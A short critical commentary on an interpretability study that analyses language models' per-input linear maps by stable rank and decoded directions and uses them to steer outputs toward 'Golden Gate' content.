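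Golden uses the stable rank to measure how many parts matter. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares. For example, singular values of 10, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 102/100 = 1.02. In a workshop version of the paper, Golden reports stable ranks for 100 short phrases. The average for the first token was 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B, so one part was much stronger than the rest.

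Golden infers that a few parts are enough to approximate the whole computation. The stable rank alone does not establish this, because it does not account for the input. If a matrix multiplies the first feature by 10 and the second by 1, its stable rank is 1.01, but for the input (0, 1) the entire output comes from the weaker part. Checking the claim would require deleting the weaker parts and measuring how much the prediction changes.

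The strongest parts often correspond to sensible words. Given "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The output directions decode to words such as "most" and "first", and some input directions decode to "bridge" and "Marin". In Qwen 3 14B, directions in early layers decode to unintelligible tokens, but recognisable concepts appear by about layer 25.

Golden also used the matrices to change what models write. The method computes a middle layer's matrix for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applies it to the embeddings of an unrelated text, and mixes the result into that layer's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". Given a sentence about visiting Arizona, Llama 3.1 8B described a "Bright Golden Gate Bridge" trail in the Grand Canyon.

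Golden takes this as evidence that the matrices capture real semantic representations. The published results are a pilot with one example for each of three models, and do not compare the method with ordinary steering, which adds a fixed vector. That comparison matters because a matrix with one dominant part sends most inputs in nearly the same output direction. If the middle-layer matrices also have one dominant part, the method may work for much the same reason as ordinary steering, and its success would be little evidence about the rest of the linear map.
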